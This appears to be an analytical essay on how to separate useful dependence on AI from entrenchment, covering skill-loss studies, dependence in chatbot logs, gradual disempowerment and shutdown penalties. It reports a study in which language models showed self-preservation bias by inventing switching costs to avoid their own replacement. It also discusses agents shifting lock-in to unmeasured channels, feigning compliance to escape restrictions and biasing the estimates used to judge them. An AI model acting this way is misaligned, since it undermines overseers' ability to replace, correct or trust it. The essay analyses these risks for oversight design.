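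Frimpong (2026) cites earlier work by the same researchers when he argues that skills don't return automatically once an AI is gone. *AI Debris* covers everything that outlasts an AI system, including altered procedures and contaminated data. One example is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped after finding that it marked down women. Journalists reported the bias that led to the withdrawal, but Frimpong notes that there is no independently verified account of how three years with the tool affected the company's later recruitment.

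His other example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is well documented but is an awkward test of after-removal loss. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Withdrawing the system didn't undo their debts, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. These families are worse off than if the system had never existed, so the definition counts their loss. But they had no reason to want the system kept running. Lasting harm to outsiders can be large without making an AI any harder to switch off. A penalty on after-removal loss would discourage both this harm and the kind that does make an AI harder to switch off, without distinguishing them.

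### A model in which skill collapses

No study has followed people for long enough to see how far a skill can fall, so some researchers have turned to mathematical models. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population with skill H, which hands a share D of its work to an AI of capability K. All three run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

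The first part is learning, which needs both practice (1 − D) and some existing skill to build on. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The small number ε lets people relearn from nothing. If everyone delegates equally, delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D),

so it grows when the AI is better than the people, and also when people copy one another.

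Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of K. With K below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. They call the result the enrichment paradox because a better AI leaves people less capable. With other settings, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

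The simulated people then had to do some tasks without AI. At a K of 0.90, doing 20 per cent of tasks unaided raised average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper correctly reports this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.305 is still well below 0.5, its threshold for resilience. Only the rule requiring 40 per cent of tasks to be done unaided raised skill above that threshold, to 0.528. Frequent AI failures had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346.

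The threshold comes from the assumed equations and settings, which include an AI that can do 70 per cent of tasks, moderate pressure to copy others and an ε of 0.01. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing is stable for any K below 1. The collapse at 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where random variation leads people to delegate. Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis and that current evidence supports only the model's rates of forgetting.

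Even that support is thin. They fitted the forgetting rate β separately for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, using one figure for each field, so the fit couldn't fail. Some of the figures also don't measure what the model needs:

- For education, they treat the 17 per cent from the Turkish school as skill lost over four sessions. It is the average gap in exams on four different topics, each taken straight after practice.
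- For medicine, they describe the Polish result as a decline after removal, although the doctors were still using AI.
- For aviation, they assume that if 38 per cent of pilots fail a test, pilots' average skill has fallen by 38 per cent.

Another fit uses school maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. It matches the scores closely with three parameters, but many other things changed in those schools over that period. The countries also had no AI tutors, so their scores aren't evidence of what happens near a K of 0.85.

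The claim that the loss is irreversible also depends on the numbers chosen. If people stop delegating altogether, the first equation implies that they take about 4.6/α to go from no skill to half of full skill. The value of α fitted to the school scores is 0.013, which gives about 350 years if the unit of time is a year. People learn bookkeeping far faster than that. The fitted α probably describes how slowly national averages change, so it is a poor guide to how fast a firm could retrain its clerks.

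The model is still useful for stating precisely the worry that a better service leads people to delegate more and so do worse if it is withdrawn. This could happen even if the AI keeps perfect records and never resists removal. If so, practice is the main way to reduce the loss, though it also reduces the benefit of using the AI. Park and colleagues also tried letting people spend the time they saved on a second skill. Overall capability rose slightly when the AI could do only one of the two jobs, but both skills collapsed when it could do both.

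### Reliance in chat transcripts

Companies that run chatbots can look for dependence in their own records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). A language model rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that it would distort the user's beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over decisions that should reflect their own values.

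Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. These ratings mostly concern what might happen. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI had written.

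They also rated "reliance and dependency" on a four-step scale. The top step is for users who can't function without the AI, with "I can't get through my day without you" as an example. Severe reliance appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about 1 in 300. The model's ratings were within one step of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale.

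People with very different histories could make a statement like the one in the example. One person may have lost the habit of making decisions since getting the AI. Another may have struggled every day for years and now has help for the first time. Losing the AI would hurt the second person badly but leave them no worse off than if they had never had it, so the whole loss is service benefit. Both would receive the same rating, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and never saw anyone without the AI.

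Transcripts can also miss losses. The accountants who forgot how to value fixed assets didn't know they had forgotten, so they couldn't have told a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately exclude most lost skills from their definition of disempowerment. Under that definition, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The definition is sensible for their question, but it leaves out a loss that would matter if the GPS failed.

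Approval ratings don't help to separate the cases either. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got more positive ratings than average. A company that trained its AI on such ratings might encourage dependence without intending to. To find out whether the reliance had left users worse off, the company would have to compare people who paused their use for a few weeks with similar people who had never started.

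### Months of evidence about services that last for years

Only the Turkish trial provides good evidence of avoidable loss, because it compared users of two versions of the same service with people who had neither. The evidence of loss is strong for the accounting firm and uncertain for the Polish centres, but neither had a gentler version of the software for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable. The fall in Italian programmers' output shows that they valued ChatGPT or were disrupted by losing it. The Norwegian trainees improved while they had the AI, which shows that the service was useful, and their later results give no sign that it harmed them.

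There is good reason not to assume that a loss seen in the first few months will keep growing. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year observational study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the AI arrived, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. If the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate instead went on falling by 21 per cent every three months, it would drop from 28 to about 11 per cent within a year. The three-year study also lacks a group that never had AI, so general improvement may have hidden some loss.

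The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had all learned the job without AI, and they did their unaided examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with it. The trial therefore doesn't show that professionals keep their skills indefinitely. Over ten years a hospital or accounting firm replaces many of its staff. If the new staff learn with an AI from the first day, they are more like the Turkish students than the Norwegian doctors, and the organization could lose a skill even if nobody who had it forgot it.

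Researchers running longer studies will also find it harder to recruit people who have never used an AI. A firm that wants to know its after-removal loss in year five would benefit from introducing the AI to its branches at different times, in random order, and recording each branch's performance beforehand. Branches still waiting for the AI provide a comparison for the early years. Once every branch has the AI, the firm can still compare different versions of it to find some of the avoidable loss.

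## Whether the distinction holds for broadly capable agents

A firm can introduce an AI bookkeeper one branch at a time because the other branches still manage without it and the firm could hire an outside bookkeeper if the trial went badly. With an agent that could do most kinds of work, there might be no branches still managing without it and no outside bookkeeper to hire. Shutdown cost would still divide into service benefit and after-removal loss, since the division is only arithmetic. But the two parts might be impossible to estimate, and the service benefit, which a penalty leaves alone, might no longer be harmless.

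### When the alternatives disappear on their own

The simplest argument against the distinction is that people's outside option can shrink even if the agent does nothing to close it off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one way this could happen, which it calls anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it and firms have less reason to train them, so the skills start to disappear before the AI does any of the work.

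Design A, the AI bookkeeper with standard ledgers, has a V_on of 160 and a V_off of 90, and a firm that never had it would be at 100. Suppose AI bookkeepers spread everywhere and people stop learning the trade. A firm that never adopted one can't replace its clerks when they retire, so it falls to 70. A firm that removes design A can't hire clerks either, so it falls to 60. Shutdown cost has risen from 70 to 100, but the after-removal loss is still 10. The extra 30 counts as service benefit, although the service hasn't improved.

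This happens because V_never here describes a world in which one firm never had the AI but every other firm did. If V_never instead describes a world in which nobody had it, it stays at 100 and the after-removal loss is 40. The single-firm comparison is right for judging one agent's conduct, since design A did nothing to stop people from training as bookkeepers. The other comparison is right for judging whether society could still manage without AI.

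Competition can distort the single-firm comparison further. If a firm without AI would have lost most of its customers to rivals, V_never might be as low as 20. Even design B, with its private format and a V_off of 50, would then leave the firm better off than if it had never had an AI, so a truncated penalty would be zero. Comparing B directly with A would still show the avoidable loss of 40.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a more troubling theoretical result, because the quality of the service causes the loss. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and the same effort produces both. For example, a clerk who works out how to treat an odd transaction learns something about the firm and adds a little to what bookkeepers know in general. If an AI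 gives good enough advice, it is sensible for the clerk to stop making the effort, but the shared knowledge then stops growing. Above some level of AI accuracy, general knowledge can eventually vanish.

The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while the stock of knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. This would limit the service itself, which a penalty on entrenchment was supposed to avoid.

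The case for a cap depends on how people respond to the AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that knowledge collapses in its model only if people sharply reduce their effort once the AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or an institutional duty could keep them learning. In the model, better sharing of what people learn also always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, without changing the AI's accuracy. So some of the loss is avoidable even here, but a professional body or regulator may be better placed than the AI to prevent it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it does not estimate how near any real profession is to the threshold.

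### Moving the loss to where nobody measures it

A capable agent might also respond to a penalty on one kind of lock-in by switching to another. Suppose an agent that runs a firm's accounts and purchasing can gain 5 points of reward either by using a private ledger format or by negotiating hundreds of supplier contracts with terms that only it can keep track of. Either option would lower V_off by 40. If the penalty covers only the ledgers, the agent keeps them in a standard format and chooses the contracts. The firm is then as locked in as it would have been with the private format, but it scores better on portability.

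A bookkeeping program has few ways to entrench itself. An agent that also writes the firm's software, deals with its customers and advises its managers has far more, and the agent's designers are unlikely to list them all. Impact penalties were originally meant to solve this problem of incomplete lists.

The agent doesn't need to plan the substitution. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems as competing populations, in which any behaviour that leads to wider deployment becomes more common. People can restrict systems they judge to be harmful, but their judgement is imperfect. Weak penalties don't change behaviour enough, and very strong ones can make looking compliant or escaping the restriction more rewarding than complying, so only penalties in between favour real compliance. The model uses simple types of behaviour, but its result is a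 reason to doubt that a designer can make up for a poor measure of entrenchment by raising its weight.

A better response is to measure the total effect by turning the agent off for a week and seeing how well the firm copes. The result would reflect both unreadable ledgers and unmanageable contracts. The substitution argument therefore succeeds against a penalty based on a checklist but is much weaker against one based on trial removals. How strong it is for broadly capable agents depends on whether such trials are feasible.

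The trials would also have to continue after launch. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk. The system gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A check at launch that no single answer could do much harm therefore becomes outdated. A firm's test of its fallback would become outdated in the same way if it were run in the first month, when the managers were still checking the agent's purchases.

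### Estimates that the agent can influence

Even with an honest agent, evidence about life without AI is becoming harder to collect. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to repeat a study of experienced software developers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The new study, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. But many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

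METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Still, it concluded that its results probably understate how much AI helps, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest effect are missing. A firm's trial removals could go wrong in the same way. If each department can opt out, the departments that depend most on the agent will opt out first, and the average will understate how much the firm depends on it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. These could improve estimates of how people who are used to AI manage without it, but they can't recover V_never, because the developers have already had the AI.

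An agent could also bias the estimates. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models judge a replacement fairly. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each comparing the test scores of a system in use with those of a candidate to replace it. The candidate was better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the system in use when playing that role, but replacing it when playing the candidate.

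An unbiased model would almost never do this, but 13 of the 23 models did it in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. Biased models often invented "switching costs" and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention when they played the system in use, then dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the candidate. The bias was worst when the two systems' scores were close, which is when a real switching cost ought to matter most.

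The prompt assigned these roles, and some models may have argued for their side because they thought that was the task. The bias is also not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in only 3.5 per cent of scenarios, and one Qwen model's rate fell from 77 to 33 per cent in the version trained to reason at length before answering. But the experiment shows that a designer shouldn't simply accept an AI's estimate of how much would be lost by removing it.

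Under a penalty on after-removal loss, an agent would instead gain by understating the cost of its removal, or by understating how well the firm was doing before the agent arrived. The reversed-role method could help detect either bias. A designer could ask a model for the same estimate in several roles and distrust any estimate that changes with the role. Asking a different AI is a weaker check than it seems, because AI systems that check one another may share the same blind spots, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns. Records from before the agent's arrival, kept in storage that it can't alter, are safer evidence, though they become less relevant every year.

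### Many small losses

A penalty on each agent can fail even if every estimate is accurate. Suppose a town has 1,000 firms, and its last bookkeeping practice needs 200 of them as customers to stay open. The practice survives when the first 800 firms adopt an AI bookkeeper, but closes when one more does. Once all 1,000 have adopted, taking the AI away from any one firm wouldn't bring the practice back. Comparing the town with and without that firm's AI therefore finds no loss, even though the AIs together closed the practice.

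Dividing the loss equally among the 1,000 agents doesn't solve this. An agent's share would be the same however it kept its ledgers, so it could reduce its penalty only by not serving the firm, and the penalty would again discourage useful work. A levy that kept the bookkeeping practice open would address the loss directly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. States that live on oil revenue, for example, rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, other states could become less responsive too. This could happen without any AI seeking power, if firms and governments simply kept choosing the cheaper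 or more effective option. Those that hold back may lose out to competitors.

Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government supports the displaced clerks out of taxes on AI profits, the clerks have an income but depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. An agent that kept flawless records and trained its users would do little to prevent this dependence, which arises because people's work is no longer needed.

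In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the decline of human influence but not feedback that slows it, such as strikes, political movements and public refusal. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it, so the process is likely to branch or reverse. This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on it. But the objection is a much weaker defense of a per-agent penalty. The town could still lose its bookkeepers while people argued about AI, and successful resistance would probably come through laws and bargaining, which act on many agents at once.

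Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. This is close to the distinction between useful dependence and entrenchment, applied to a whole society. They also expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people have more reason to get round a limit when it sacrifices more value. This is a reason to draw the distinction wherever possible. A rule that bans private ledger formats takes little away from users, so it should last longer than one that slows every AI bookkeeper.

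### What a capable agent can do about it

Capability also makes it easier to avoid entrenchment. A basic bookkeeping program can export a file, but a more capable agent could also explain every unusual entry, write a manual for the clerks, set them practice problems based on last year's accounts, and rehearse a handover with a rival. If these extras raised V_off from 90 to 98 without making the service worse, most of design A's after-removal loss would have been avoidable. The same abilities make the test stricter, because a loss that was unavoidable for a simple program may count as entrenchment for an agent that could easily have prevented it.

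Catalini and colleagues expect agents to erode many switching costs. Firms have been reluctant to leave their accounting, payroll and customer databases because of the work involved in converting old data, updating recurring payments, changing settings and notifying everyone affected. These tasks have clear measures of success, such as whether the data arrived and the payment went through, so an agent can do them and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. A supplier that kept its customers only because of this work then loses its hold on them.

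Two kinds of lock-in would remain. First, a firm may be unable to export the context its old system has built up, such as a unique history of interactions that improved the system's model. Second, other people may refuse to move. An agent can copy a firm's business contacts to a new network but can't make them use it, though it can ease the switch by keeping the firm active on both networks.

This prediction comes from economic theory and isn't backed by measurements of how long real migrations take. It also leaves out certification, which mattered at the Pentagon. An agent might have rebuilt many of the workflows around a new model, but people would still have had to make sure the model was safe to use. Catalini and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that checking an AI's work depends on scarce human time and expertise, and that AI's output grows faster than people's capacity to check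 it. Their argument implies that switching systems could become quick while deciding whether to trust the new one stayed slow.

A firm that loses all its AIs needs people who can do the work, and Catalini and colleagues think such people may become scarcer. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work as juniors, so a firm that automates that work stops producing experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They also think AI could help people learn much faster through simulated practice, and they suggest that firms rotate juniors through supervised checking and teach them with records of past failures.

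Training people to keep them in practice should work well for a few functions, but it takes up their time however good the teacher is. An agent that runs thirty functions could keep clear records for all of them at almost no cost, whereas a firm that wanted people in practice at all thirty would need to employ them. As agents become more capable, the losses from bad records and awkward formats should therefore become easier to avoid, while the loss of practised people may grow and be too expensive to prevent. Much of the remaining loss would come from useful dependence, which a penalty on entrenchment is designed to exclude.

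### An AI with the goal of shutting down

Useful dependence can be dangerous even if the AI has no wish to survive. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs inside a weak barrier surrounded by a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two that the AI can press. The designers make the weak barrier just hard enough that any AI able to do something dangerous could also get through it. An AI that became too capable would then switch itself off before it did any harm.

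Conitzer raises the possibility that this works too well for too long. The AI is very powerful but fails for a long time to reach the switch, so it keeps helping, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. When it finally reaches the switch, they lose it at a moment they didn't choose. This AI never resisted shutdown or tried to make itself indispensable. People relied on it because it was good at its work.

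They might fall back on an earlier AI that was slightly less capable and had never reached the switch. Conitzer thinks this could work if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. But if the AI escaped because something in the world had changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier AIs might now be able to shut themselves down too. He suggests barriers that an AI either gets through immediately or never gets through, so that people find out before they depend on it. He doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

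The scenario shows that removing an AI's incentive to survive addresses the danger that it will disable the switch, but doesn't reduce the harm from losing the AI. The AI also has no reason to prepare people for its departure unless somebody gives it one, such as a penalty on after-removal loss. That penalty would lead the AI to put its records in order, but it wouldn't replace the service, so people whose survival depended on the AI would need a fallback that they had tested in advance.

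### A world that needs AI to cope

Some AI safety researchers doubt that impact penalties would help with the main danger. They expect AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people have to rely on AI to get anything done and can no longer choose where they are going. If this ends badly, it will probably be because the trouble built up over months or years while pressure from others kept everyone from stopping, not because an AI that somebody wanted to have a small effect had a large one. On this view, limiting single large effects is mainly useful if people have already agreed not to transform the world with AI and only fear doing so by accident.

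Part of this objection doesn't apply to a penalty on after-removal loss, because that penalty can add up small losses over many years. An AI that gradually left a firm unable to work without it would incur the penalty even if no single action stood out. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a firm needs an AI to defend its network because attackers are using AI too. The firm would have been ruined if it had never had one, so V_never is very low and nearly all of the loss from shutting it down is service benefit. The penalty is correctly close to zero because the AI has entrenched nothing, but the firm still can't turn it off.

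Sienicki and Sienicki propose judging delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice, not by whether they keep a formal right to withdraw. The defending AI fails that test even though it has done nothing wrong. Fewer attacks would help, as would an agreement that made defence less urgent, but no change to the defending AI's reward can bring about either.

### A scheduling assistant and an agent that runs a firm

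How much a penalty can do depends on whether the designer can estimate three things: how people would have fared without the AI, which design would provide about the same benefit with the least loss, and what happens when the AI is gone. The table compares an assistant that arranges a firm's meetings and shifts with an agent that runs most of the firm, including its accounts, purchasing, software and customer service.

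| | Scheduling assistant | Agent that runs most of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The world where it was never deployed | Old calendars and similar firms give a fair estimate for some years | Mostly guesswork, since the firm might have been a different size or have closed |
| The design with the least loss | Several rival products to compare | Comparable for single functions, but perhaps not for the whole agent |
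| A trial removal | A week of some confusion and missed meetings | Affordable for one function at a time, possibly ruinous for all of them |

The distinction is fairly easy to apply to the scheduling assistant, because the designer can compare how long staff take to recover from losing each of several rival products and penalise the avoidable part of that time.

Testing the larger agent one function at a time can badly understate how much the firm depends on it. Suppose the agent runs ten functions, each of which would take five people to do by hand, and the firm has six people who can fill in on any of them. Every function passes its test, because the six can cover it while the agent runs the other nine. But if the agent stopped altogether, the firm would need fifty people. The tests would also miss links between functions, such as a payroll that people can run by hand only while the agent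 is still supplying the hours worked.

Separate agents from different suppliers would be easier to test and replace, and less likely to fail together. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed them back, and find that replacing several specialised systems with one global system worsens learning in at least one respect. This gives some theoretical support for variety, though it concerns knowledge rather than shutdown. But a firm that split up its agent would lose some benefit, since one agent that sees both the orders and the accounts can do things that two separate agents can't.

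### Where something other than a penalty is needed

Designers can still measure a penalty for a broad agent wherever they can compare two ways of doing the same job. This covers file formats, records, passwords, contract terms and the time needed to hand over a single function. The comparison doesn't require V_never, and if the tests don't depend on the agent's own reports, the agent can usually improve its score only by making itself easier to leave. Losses in these areas may become a smaller share of the total as agents improve, but they are easy to prevent and would make it much harder for a firm to recover from a failure.

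Losses that many agents cause together need a rule. A regulator could require a minimum number of trained people in a region, or the minimum service without AI that Perez proposes, and charge the cost to everyone who benefits. Firms are unlikely to pay for this voluntarily. In Lo and Zhao's model, checking which AI systems behave well is costly, but people who don't check also benefit, so people tend to leave the checking to others. The rule would also have to be permanent, because in the same model the good behaviour that restrictions produce gradually erodes once they end.

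Staged deployment suits losses that nobody can estimate in advance. Before a firm hands over purchasing as well as bookkeeping, it could show that its staff can take back the bookkeeping. Before it hands over a tenth function, it should show that they can take back several at once, because tests of single functions don't reveal whether there are enough people to run several together. Each stage has to last long enough for skills to fade, and the firm has to repeat the earlier tests as its staff change. This is slow, and a firm whose rivals skip the stages may not be able to afford the delay, so the law might have to require the stages in the riskiest industries.

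That leaves functions that people couldn't manage without the AI, even though it has entrenched nothing. No measurement can determine how much of this dependence is acceptable, because the answer depends on how bad a failure could be and who would suffer. A firm's managers can reasonably decide to risk some late invoices, but they shouldn't decide alone for people who rely on a water supply or a hospital, and the agent shouldn't decide at all. Whoever is responsible needs to make the decision before handing the function over, while refusing is still practical.
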